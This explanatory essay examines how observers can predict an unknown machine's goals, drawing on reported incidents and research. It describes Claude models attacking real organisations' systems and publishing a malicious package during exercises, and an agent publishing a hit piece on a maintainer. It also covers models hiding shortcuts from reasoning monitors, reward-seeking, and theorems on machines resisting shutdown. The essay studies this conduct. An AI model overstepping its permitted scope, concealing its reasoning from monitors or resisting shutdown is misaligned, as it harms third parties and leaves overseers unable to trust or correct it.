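Anthropic could rerun its own models after a similar set of incidents. In four cases, Claude models attacked real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In July, Anthropic said that three of these incidents were closer to operational failures, and that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. It based this explanation on the models' reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet simulated. Anthropic withdrew the explanation in September 2026, in *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

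In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. The model could have written the same text about simulations in any of three cases. It may have been honestly mistaken about where it was. It may have been reckless, pursuing the task without caring enough whether the systems were real. Or it may have known that they were real and written about simulations to conceal this.

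Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of real systems by showing each piece on its own to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model reached that conclusion in its reasoning about 1% of the time. Part of this gap is reasonable because the copies had not seen the instruction saying that there was no internet access. The test shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the signs, but it doesn't show why the model dismissed them.

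The replays were more informative. Researchers rewound a transcript to just before an important decision, changed what the model had seen, and let it continue. They did the same with Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional company in its exercise.

| Model and its stated view | What researchers added | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5: the internet is simulated | Stronger evidence that it was real | The model said it might be real 88% of the time, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before (around 45%) |
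| Mythos 5: the internet is simulated | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, but sometimes looked for a simulated one |
| Opus 4.7: the company is real but part of the exercise | A record showing a long-established business | It acted on the company's site 67% of the time, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7: the company is real but part of the exercise | A banner saying that access was not permitted | It acted on the site 23% of the time, mostly just reading |
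| Opus 4.7: the company is real but part of the exercise | A forceful note from the operator prohibiting access | It left the site alone |

When Mythos 5 was given reasons to doubt that the company was simulated, it wrote about them but carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. This is what one would expect if it was reckless, whereas if it had made an honest mistake, the doubts should have made it more cautious. Opus 4.7's behaviour fits its stated view better. It already accepted that the company was real, so further proof made no difference, but it mostly backed off when it learned that it didn't have permission.

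The evidence against concealment is weaker. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions and no sign of a goal beyond the exercise. But Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers told it the answers were private, compared with 13% otherwise. Some of its answers also contradicted each other, so they couldn't all have been honest reports of what it believed.

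Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, using a tool that turns it into plain-language descriptions. The model's reasoning referred to a simulation during 234 actions, and in 44 of them the tool's descriptions suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce false descriptions. Recklessness is therefore well supported, but Mythos 5 may also have had doubts it didn't write down.

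In the replays, reminding Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in the task stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. Even observers who knew the model's goal and instructions would have predicted its behaviour badly unless they also knew how recently someone had repeated those instructions.

### Testing whether reasoning is faithful

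Recorded reasoning is faithful if it reports the considerations that determined what the machine did. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested faithfulness by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to match a hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, so the test doesn't depend on trusting the model's account of itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

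Training can also make reasoning less faithful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its reasoning revealed that it was cheating on programming tasks. Under enough of this pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it, so they advised developers not to put strong pressure on written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall didn't show that it was taking fewer shortcuts overall. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its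 reasoning. We can't tell whether the unknown maker of a machine also avoided doing so.

Misleading reasoning can make a monitor less effective than having no reasoning to read. When Anthropic ran an automated monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. It flagged about half when researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results.

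But what a model writes can also determine what it does next. In another of the incidents, an internal research model at Anthropic broke into an outside system, then recognised a real company's name and stopped. When researchers replayed this moment many times, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. They then wrote the start of its next piece of reasoning. When they wrote that the environment was real, the model always backed off, and when they wrote that it was simulated, it never did. Reading such a model's reasoning before it acts could therefore help predict the action, even if the reasoning doesn't fully explain it.

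Turing's likelihood ratio helps in judging which statements to trust. If the harbour vessel writes in its log that it is only mapping the seabed, this is weak evidence, because an attacker with a cover story could have written the same. An entry stating that ramming the tanker is forbidden but should go ahead anyway would be much stronger evidence, because a vessel trying to look harmless would be unlikely to write it. The Hugging Face agents wrote openly about cheating and breaking rules, which is a good reason to take their account seriously. Mythos 5's remarks about simulations were weaker evidence because they served as excuses for what it was doing.

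### Asking the machine about itself

Observers can also ask a machine that uses language what it wants or what it would do, and this sometimes works surprisingly well. Many of the AuditBench models admitted their planted goals until researchers trained them not to. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models to choose risky options in economic decisions, using examples that never described this tendency. When asked about themselves, the models said they were inclined to take risks. Models trained to write insecure code could also report that their code was insecure. These results suggest that a model can learn about its own habits without being told about them, but these models had no particular reason to hide what they had learned.

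Anthropic's internal research model gave a self-description that was accurate but easy to misread. Researchers asked it 300 times whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no 225 times, but in 210 of those cases it carried on with the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do. In a separate experiment, researchers gave it only unambiguous evidence that the environment was real, and it never tried to attack the real targets but started looking for simulated ones instead. So its answer was correct about what it would do if it were certain, but someone who relied on that answer would have underestimated how often it would go ahead when it could still argue that the target was simulated.

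Answers can also depend on how observers ask. In 75% of its answers, Opus 4.7 said it was authorised to attack the company's site. When researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, it admitted every time that it had no permission. The second question may have made the model consider something it had ignored, or shown it which answer the researchers expected.

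Mythos 5's answer shifted the other way under questioning, from a 5% chance that its target was real to 1 or 2% after researchers asked why it was continuing despite that risk. The harbour master would do better to ask the same question in several ways, compare the answers, and check them against replays if he has a copy of the vessel's software. Investigators from METR and Redwood couldn't do any of this with the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

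### If the machine uses no human language

The harbour vessel's controller may turn camera images directly into rudder movements without producing any text. The harbour master would then have no written record of its mistaken beliefs or rejected plans. Without such a record in the Hugging Face case, investigators would have had to guess that the agents were worried about a nonexistent scorer before they could test that idea.

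Machines could also exchange messages in a code of their own. Even the Hugging Face agents' abbreviated English was difficult to follow. Wijk and colleagues first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They could correct the mistake because they had complete transcripts in a language they knew. To interpret an unfamiliar code, observers would have to match signals with events, and this would require assumptions about the machine's beliefs, just as Davidson's interpreter has to make assumptions about a stranger's beliefs.

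Replays don't require language, though. With a working copy of the controller, the engineers could remove the tanker from a recording of the harbour and see whether the rudder movements change. But they would have to think of the tanker themselves, whereas they might have read about it in a written log.

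## What does tracing its origin add?

If the harbour vessel keeps no log, its makers may still have records, such as a customer's order, a specification, or notes on how they trained the controller. These records are part of the vessel's provenance (who made it, from what, and by what process). Finding the makers would let us again use the two methods of prediction that Bostrom tied to a machine's origin, which rely on a competent designer or a copied human mind. But makers can be hard to find, and they don't always know what their machine is pursuing.

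### Who made Hunter Alpha?

On 11 March 2026, a free language model called Hunter Alpha appeared without a maker's name on OpenRouter, a platform where developers can use many companies' models. Many developers suspected that it was an early version of DeepSeek's next model, V4. Baptista (2026) set out the evidence in the Reuters article *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*.

When Reuters questioned Hunter Alpha, it described itself as Chinese and said its training data ended in May 2025, the same month that DeepSeek's own chatbot gave. It wouldn't name its developer. Its profile listed a trillion parameters and a context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) of up to a million tokens, both similar to the figures in press reports about DeepSeek's V4. The engineer Daniel Dewhurst thought the strongest signal was the model's style of reasoning, which he called "hard to disguise".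 Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, disagreed. He found that its architectural patterns and token-related behaviour differed from those of DeepSeek's existing models, and judged that it was probably not V4.

Ozkul was right. On the day the article came out, the phone and car maker Xiaomi said that Hunter Alpha was an early test build of its own model, MiMo-V2-Pro.

Most of the clues had been weak. Any model trained at about the same time might have the same cut-off date, and million-token windows are common. When *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) investigated a different anonymous model that August, 48 of the 422 models in OpenRouter's catalogue had a window exactly the same size as Hunter Alpha's.

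Dewhurst's clue was better, and he may have been right about how the model was made. According to The Standard, Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's team, used to be a researcher at DeepSeek and has written about building its R1 model. If Luo's team reused some of DeepSeek's methods, the model's reasoning style would be evidence of those methods, not of which company built it. Nobody outside Xiaomi seems to know whether the team did.

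### Measuring how alike two models are

Statistical tests try to replace such impressions with a number. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed one for finding out whether somebody made model $g$ by modifying model $f$. It needs only black-box access:

1. Choose up to a few thousand random prompts whose next word is hard to guess.
2. Give them to both models and calculate $\mu$, the share of prompts on which the two produce the same first token.
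3. Do the same for $g$ and each of several control models, which resemble $f$ in purpose but can't be the parent of $g$.
4. Report a link only if $\mu$ is higher than the figure for every control, by more than chance would explain.

Suppose $g$ agrees with the suspected parent on 400 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 340. If the true agreement rates were equal, a gap that large would occur about three times in a thousand, so the test would indicate a link.

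The controls matter because unrelated models also agree fairly often. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, 55% of the links they reported were real in one collection of models, and under 10% in a more varied one. Using more prompts didn't help, because the test then detected fainter resemblances, including some between models with no common origin. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that two models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its real descendant. Someone who tested Hunter Alpha against DeepSeek without a Xiaomi model among the controls might therefore have found a convincing link.

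Other tests rely on models' odd but consistent preferences. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models in four languages for things like a random number from 1 to 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all thirty times when asked in English, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. Bruckner then measured the distance between two models' answers, much as one might compare fingerprints.

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, did something similar with requests such as "Name a poet". An unknown model's answers give each known model $m$ a score:

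$$\text{score}(m) = \sum_i \log \frac{k_i + 0.1}{t_i + 0.1\,d_i}$$

The sum runs over the unknown model's answers. For answer number $i$, $k_i$ is how many times model $m$ has given the same answer to the same question, $t_i$ is how many times Parikh asked $m$ that question, and $d_i$ is one more than the number of different answers that all the models gave to it. The 0.1 stops a single answer that $m$ has not given before from ruling $m$ out. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so this is Turing's factor principle with 94 hypotheses. One unusual answer, such as "petrichor" when most other models say "lavender", is strong evidence of which model gave it.

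### What token counts reveal

Ozkul's mention of token-related behaviour suggests another kind of evidence. Each model divides text into tokens in its own way, and the service reports the number of tokens in a prompt for billing. The count also includes any hidden instructions that the service adds. If two services divide text in the same way, and their hidden instructions are $h_1$ and $h_2$ tokens long, then for every text $u$

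$$\text{count}_1(u) - \text{count}_2(u) = h_1 - h_2$$

so the difference stays the same however long the text is.

Xi used this on Ox Alpha, an anonymous model that appeared in August 2026. Ox Alpha's counts were exactly 75 higher than those of two GLM models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on both short and long texts. An unrelated model also differed from Ox Alpha by 75 on short prompts, but the difference ranged from 69 to 77 on the full set of texts. Xi also compared Ox Alpha's context window and maximum output with the catalogue, which left six candidates out of 422. By 23 August this evidence pointed to Zhipu's GLM-5.3 line, and three days later the company confirmed that the model was GLM-5.3-Flash.

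That is a good result, but it's a single case. Chen (2026) tested the idea on more models in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*. A threshold that perfectly separated related from unrelated models in twelve pairs did much worse on twelve new pairs, and missed the link between two versions of DeepSeek V4. If Ozkul relied on token counts, similar evidence could have led him to conclude that one of DeepSeek's own models came from somewhere else. Although matching counts are good evidence that two models process text in the same way, a mismatch is poor evidence that they have different makers.

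| Test | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Did somebody make this model from that one? | 90–95% of reported links were real, and the test found 80–90% of real links |
| Bruckner | Is this the model it claims to be? | Wrong 7.3% of the time for both genuine models and impostors |
| Bruckner | Which family does it belong to? | Right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance |
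| Parikh | Which of 94 known models is it? | Right 92.5% of the time after 40 answers, against 1.1% by chance |
| Chen | Are these two models in the same family? | Found two of four related pairs and wrongly linked neither of two unrelated pairs; the other six gave too little data |

Tracing is most accurate at its easiest task, choosing from a list that contains the right answer. Hunter Alpha couldn't have been on such a list, because Xiaomi hadn't released it. Parikh's method could at best have named a close relative, and Bruckner's results suggest that relatives are hard to recognise. In Bruckner's data, a later Xiaomi model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, was closest to Alibaba's Qwen models. An Nvidia model built from Llama was also closer to Qwen than to any Llama, probably because Nvidia had trained it so much further. Added instructions make recognition harder too. Even a one-line system prompt (text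 placed before the user's message) lowered the accuracy of Parikh's method by 6 to 16 percentage points.

The harbour master would want a test that can return "unknown", and Xi's procedure allows the answer "cannot attribute". Sometimes that is the only answer the evidence supports. For example, an anonymous model called Big Pickle appeared in November 2025, and nobody had claimed it by late August 2026.

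### Comparing the contents of two machines

Engineers who can copy the machine's software have stronger tests of its origin. Shuffling a neural network's internal units, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does, so two networks that began from different random numbers are unlikely to have similar units in the same positions. A network and its modified copy usually do, because further training changes the units without moving them.

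Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, matched each unit in one network with the most similar unit in another and checked whether the matches were in the same positions. They identified all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of models and could calculate the exact probability of a false alarm. Shuffling the units of a copied model would defeat this test. Their second test still works after shuffling, but it doesn't provide an exact error rate.

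Kuditipudi and colleagues used the suspected parent's training records instead. A language model remembers examples from late in its training better than earlier ones, and models made from it keep some of this pattern. They checked whether more than 40 modified models gave higher probability to the parent's later examples. For all but six, the chance of an unrelated model showing a pattern this strong was about one in a hundred million or less. But the test requires knowing the order of the parent's training data, which an opponent is unlikely to supply.

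The argument about shuffled units doesn't depend on the network being a language model. If the harbour vessel recognises ships with a modified version of a public image-recognition network, the engineers might be able to prove it. They would then know which network the makers started from, but not who the makers are, because anyone can download it. The test would miss a network that learned by imitating another's outputs, because Zhu and colleagues count such a network as independent even though it may have picked up the other's behaviour.

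### What the maker's identity is worth

Suppose the harbour master traces a number on the hull to an unfriendly navy. In Turing's rule, this changes his starting odds. Instead of 60% for mapping, 30% for guarding and 10% for attack, he might start with 10%, 40% and 50%. After the same four days of watching, the chance that the vessel is waiting to attack would then be 21% instead of 6%. These numbers are invented too, but the example shows that learning who owns the vessel can matter more than several days of observation.

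The harbour master knows what navies use boats for, so the navy's name changes which goals seem likely. The name would help less if the navy had bought the vessel from a survey company, loaded somebody else's software and given it new orders. Several parties can shape a machine, and the one that matters most for predicting its goals may be the hardest to trace.

### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

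In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the library, rejected it. The agent then published a 1,100-word attack on him, which he took as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for building agents, and its operator was unknown.

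In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a series of blog posts, Shambaugh investigated whether a person was behind the attack. He obtained the agent's activity record from GitHub, the site where it submitted code. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours after it started. A few days later an anonymous person claimed to be the operator, and Shambaugh estimated the probability of three explanations.

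| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Some of the evidence he gave for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote the attack without instructions or approval | 75% | The 59 hours of activity; long, researched posts written too quickly for a person; a style typical of AI; no other attacks, and an apology afterwards |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | The operator could have sent messages at any time, waited six days to come forward and stayed anonymous |
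| A person pretended to be an AI agent | 5% | No such attack had happened before; one study estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents |

The activity record is strong evidence against the third explanation, because few people could keep up that pace for 59 hours. It does little to distinguish between the other two, because it would look the same whether or not an operator had typed "write something about him" in the seventh hour. Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, but much of that activity was replies to other people, so the plot mostly reflected when American users were awake.

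The writing style has the same limitation. The agent's posts had the dashes, bold type and short leading questions common in AI text, while the operator's post had spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. This suggests that software wrote the attack, but doesn't show whose idea it was. Shambaugh had to rely on weaker evidence to separate the first two explanations. Someone who wanted to cause trouble would probably not have stopped after one attack and let the agent apologise. The attack also stayed online after the apology, which suggests that nobody was paying much attention. His odds of nearly four to one seem reasonable, but they depend partly on how far one believes the operator.

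### What the instruction file explained

According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator claims that MJ Rathbun was a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator also claims to have neither requested the attack nor read it before it went online. Nobody has verified this account, and Shambaugh notes that both it and the instruction file published with it could be invented. The agent had posted a nearly identical file on its blog, but the operator could post there too, so the match is weak confirmation.

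If the file is genuine, it explains the tone of the attack. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" that should have strong opinions, support free speech, and not back down when it was right. But it didn't mention attacking anyone, and its only firm rules were not to be obnoxious and not to leak private information. Someone who read the file beforehand might have expected a rude reply to the rejection, but probably not a researched article about the person who rejected the code. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards.

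The file may not even record what the operator wanted. It included an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared. Shambaugh therefore split his first explanation into two possibilities. The operator may have written a combative file, or the agent may have made it more combative over time, in which case the agent wrote some of its own instructions.

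Running copies of the agent with and without particular lines of the file could show which lines mattered. But the operator had switched between several companies' models, so the copies would need the right model as well as the right file.

Outsiders would also have had trouble working out the agent's instructions from its writing. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) identified the model behind a conversation 98% of the time. They could tell which of two system prompts an agent had about 91% of the time, but a classifier choosing among many prompts struggled to exceed 63%. It is apparently much easier to identify an agent's model than its instructions.

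### When training teaches the wrong goal

If the operator told the truth, the intended goal was to fix bugs, and knowing that goal would not have let anyone predict the attack. A machine that learned its behaviour can also pursue a goal its makers did not intend, even if they rewarded exactly what they wanted. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The machine learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it elsewhere.

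In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. In another game, an agent needed keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. After training in levels where keys were scarce, it collected many more than it could use in levels where they were plentiful.

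In CoinRun the reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward in every training level, so training could not favour one over the other. The boat that looped in a harbour to collect points failed for a different reason, which was that its makers had rewarded the wrong thing.

The harbour vessel's makers might have rewarded it for keeping boats away from a fuel pier, which was the only pier with lights in every training exercise. It might then have learned to guard lit piers. In a new harbour, it could ignore the fuel pier and harass boats near a lit ferry terminal. The makers would sincerely say that they had built a guard for fuel piers, and the reward function would be consistent with their account.

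The training records would be more useful than an interview. They would show the harbour master that the fuel pier had always been lit. This would suggest a specific rival theory, which would be easy to test by switching off the lights.

### Which motives does training favour?

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) try to predict more generally what goals training will produce. They start from the principle that training strengthens whatever in a model leads to the behaviour it selects, so we should expect models to have motives that lead to that behaviour.

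Several very different motives pass this test:

- *Seeking selection itself.* The model wants a high reward, or whatever else causes training to favour it.
- *Scheming.* The model has some other long-term goal and behaves well in training because being selected will help it to pursue that goal later.
- *A patchwork.* The model has many separate drives that apply in different contexts and together produce well-rewarded behaviour.

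A model that wanted what its makers intended could also do well, if the reward matched their intentions. All of these models might guard the fuel pier perfectly in training. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that models that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different results in deployment. Selection therefore rules out some motives but leaves several possible. Which of these a model ends up with depends partly on which motives the training process tends to produce in the first place, and researchers know much less about that.

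The follow-up also notes that the model leaves out reflection. A machine that thinks about its own motives might revise them in ways that training never selected for.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a test for the first motive. Suppose a model comes to believe that its grader prefers list comprehensions to for-loops, which are two ways of writing the same Python code. If it starts using list comprehensions, it may want the reward, or it may assume that users have the same preference. The researchers therefore trained the model further on invented documents to make it believe that the grader and the users (or developers) had opposite preferences, so that it couldn't satisfy both.

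They did this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more often. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to seek its grader's approval. It also fits the behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, most of which were trying to learn about a scorer. But the evidence comes from one run of one model, and safety training might have changed the result.

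Training on many different tasks might also favour seeking reward. If a model has 1,000 training episodes in one environment, a habit that works only there can earn a reward in all of them. If the episodes are spread evenly over 100 environments, that habit can earn a reward in only ten episodes, while a habit of working out what scores points can still earn a reward in all 1,000.

This would complicate the usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation, which is to vary the training. If the coin's position varies, always running to the right stops working. But getting the coin still earns the reward every time, so moving the coin can't separate wanting the coin from wanting the reward. If the arithmetic above is a fair guide, adding many other games would make wanting the reward more likely. An observer who knew only that a machine had been trained on a wide range of tasks would have some reason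 to suspect that it cares about being scored well, and should consider how it might behave when it isn't being scored.

### If nobody knows how it learned

Goal misgeneralisation doesn't depend on a particular training method. Any machine that learned from a limited range of situations could have picked up a goal that only happened to fit them. But without the training records, observers can't tell which features happened to go together during training, so they know the goal may differ from the intended one but not how.

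Mallen and Shlegeris's principle applies beyond today's AI models, since it requires only a process that keeps some behaviours and discards others. The evolutionary algorithm that produced Thompson's circuit was such a process. But no one can use the principle to make specific predictions without knowing what the process selected for.

The findings about graders apply to fewer machines. A machine can seek a grader's approval only if it represents the fact that something is grading it. A large language model can do this because its training text describes how people train such models. A small network that turns camera images into rudder movements probably can't, so we can infer almost nothing about it from the o3 results. Højmark and colleagues' method wouldn't work on it either, because they used written documents to change their models' beliefs.

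If programmers wrote the vessel's instructions by hand, none of these accounts of training applies. Errors in the code could still make the vessel behave differently from what they intended, but engineers can look for those errors directly. Analysts worked out Stuxnet's target by examining its code, though nobody had admitted writing it.

The harbour vessel may also still be learning. A commenter on Mallen and Shlegeris's post asked what happens to their model if an AI keeps learning after release, since selection would then continue too. If the vessel earns a point whenever a boat turns away, and the harbour master tells small boats to keep clear every time it charges at one, he is training it to charge. Even a complete and honest account of how its makers built it would leave out this later training.

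## Can anything be predicted of every capable machine?

If nobody can trace the harbour vessel's makers or read its software, the harbour master can still ask what would be useful to the vessel whatever its goal. This is the last of Bostrom's three routes to prediction, which relies on convergent instrumental reasons. The argument is short, but people disagree about how much follows from it.

### The chess robot

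Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. The example in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot that only wants to play chess. Even without fear or greed, it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, because then it couldn't play, and a reason to get more computing power, perhaps by breaking into other machines, because that would help it play better. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its goal, because a robot that no longer cares about chess will play less of it.

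Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that such systems would spread copies of themselves so that losing one would matter less. Each copy would usually still protect itself, because it could be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of another copy's.

Bostrom listed five instrumental goals of this kind and was careful about the exceptions.

| Instrumental goal | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
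|---|---|---|
| Continuing to exist | The machine can keep working toward its final goal | The goal doesn't extend into the future, or a copy could do the work |
| Keeping the same final goal | Its future self will keep pursuing that goal | Others would treat it better if it had a different goal, it has a goal about its own goals, or part of the goal costs too much to store |
| Better reasoning and more information | It makes better decisions | The improvement costs more than it gains, or good advice is available |
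| Better technology | It gets more from the same inputs | Developing the technology and learning to use it costs too much |
| More resources | It has more energy and material to work with | It can't use them cheaply, or equally powerful rivals already hold them |

Some of these exceptions are ordinary. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. A machine that others don't trust might make keeping its promises a final goal and let them check that it had adopted this goal. Omohundro describes a more hostile version, in which a machine adopts a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm the machine itself, and reveals this desire to deter attacks.

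Bostrom also warned that a machine's behaviour may be hard to predict even when these reasons apply, because it may find methods that observers haven't considered. The harbour vessel could protect itself by fleeing, hiding among fishing boats, or making itself so useful that the port keeps it running.

### Counting rewards

"Most goals" is vague when there are infinitely many possible goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made it precise for machines that choose optimally among a finite number of states. Their main theorem covers machines that maximise average reward over unlimited time, so the reward depends on where the machine ends up.

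Suppose the harbour vessel can end up permanently at the pier, at the harbour mouth, out at sea, or switched off. Staying on leaves the first three open, and shutting down leaves only the fourth. Draw a reward for each of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution. Each is equally likely to get the highest reward, so shutting down is best in a quarter of draws and staying on is best in three quarters. If staying on leaves $n$ end states open and shutting down leaves one, then

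$$P(\text{staying on is best}) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

The theorem doesn't require random draws. Take a reward function that favours shutdown, with 10 points for being off and 3, 2 and 1 for the other end states. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four end states. Being off gets the 10 in six of them, and staying on is best in the other 18. So it's easy to write a reward function that favours shutdown, but three times as many arrangements of the same numbers favour staying on as favour shutdown.

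The general version compares two sets of long-run outcomes, $D$ and $D'$, where an outcome is the share of time the machine spends in each state if it carries on forever. At least as many rearrangements favour $D$ as favour $D'$ if two symmetry conditions hold:

- *$D$ contains a copy of $D'$.* Swapping some pairs of states must turn every outcome in $D'$ into an outcome in $D$. In the harbour, it's enough to swap "off" with "at the pier".
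- *The other outcomes are separate.* No state that appears in $D$ or $D'$ may also appear in any other outcome that some reward function would make uniquely best.

If $D$ also contains an outcome outside the copy, and some reward function would make that outcome uniquely best, then $D$ has an advantage rather than a tie. A similar result holds for machines that discount future rewards, but it requires symmetries that are harder to find in real environments.

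Turner and colleagues apply the theorem to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player. A dead player can't reach any other end state, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

They define a state's power as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well the machine could do from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

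Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total discounted reward available from state $s$. The formula subtracts the reward for $s$ because the machine is already in that state. The fraction in front puts the result on the scale of a single step's reward.

Seeking power in this sense isn't always the best choice for most goals. In one example, one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first route is best for only a third of the goals drawn. It gives access to more end states but is a detour to two of them. The harbour master therefore can't assume that the vessel will always take the route that keeps the most options open.

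### What the count assumes

Few real machines choose optimally. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the result to many that don't, including some that choose partly at random. Symmetry makes this possible. Suppose the rewards are random and the vessel treats the four end states alike except for their rewards. It will then end up switched off a quarter of the time, whether it picks the best end state, picks the worst, or ignores the rewards.

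This is useful for an unfamiliar machine because observers can make the prediction without knowing whether its planner is competent. But the prediction would fail for a vessel whose software treated shutdown specially, for example by switching everything off whenever its uncertainty was high.

The figure of three quarters also depends on how observers divide up the end states. If being off at the pier, off at the mouth and off at sea count as three different states, shutting down also leaves three end states open, and staying on is better in only half of the draws. The share also falls to half if the three places where the vessel could stay on always have the same reward, because they then amount to a single draw.

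Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards rather than choosing them at random. The harbour master likewise knows something about why people buy boats. Counting the arrangements of rewards is most relevant when he has no such information, but he then also has the least reason to believe that they are all equally likely.

### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a rational machine would do if we knew nothing about its desires. He first points out that a machine won't necessarily try to get more resources just because having them might help it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow, for example, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and might not work. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice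 the others for one.

Some people reply that a superintelligent machine could acquire resources at very little cost. Gallow points out that a cost is something the machine doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about its desires.

He represents desires by a function $D$ that gives a number to each complete way the world could go, which he calls a world. The desires count as random if they meet three conditions:

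1. We expect every world to satisfy the machine equally well.
2. For each world, the machine is as likely to be more satisfied than we expect as to be less satisfied by the same amount.
3. Learning how much the machine likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

Random desires are then equally likely to favour either of any two options with different expected consequences. If the vessel has only one choice to make, between surrender and escape, we should consider the two equally likely.

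With three or more options, some can be more likely than others. Let $P_A(W)$ be the probability of world $W$ if the machine takes option $A$. If the desire for each world is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, our uncertainty about how much the machine values $A$ has the standard deviation

$$\sigma \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

The standard deviation of an option's value is $\sigma$ if its result is certain and about $0.71\sigma$ if it is an even gamble between two worlds. A gamble's value is an average, so it is less likely to be extreme. If the machine can choose one certain result or either of two such gambles, it will choose the certain result about 37% of the time and each gamble about 32% of the time. So the machine is slightly biased toward options that leave less to chance.

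Gallow also finds a bias toward keeping choices open. Suppose someone offers the machine a different prize each day for five days, and the game ends as soon as it takes one. The first day's prize has a one in five chance of being its favourite, so there is an 80% chance that it should wait. Turner and colleagues' theorem uses the same arithmetic, so the two papers' results are closer than one might expect.

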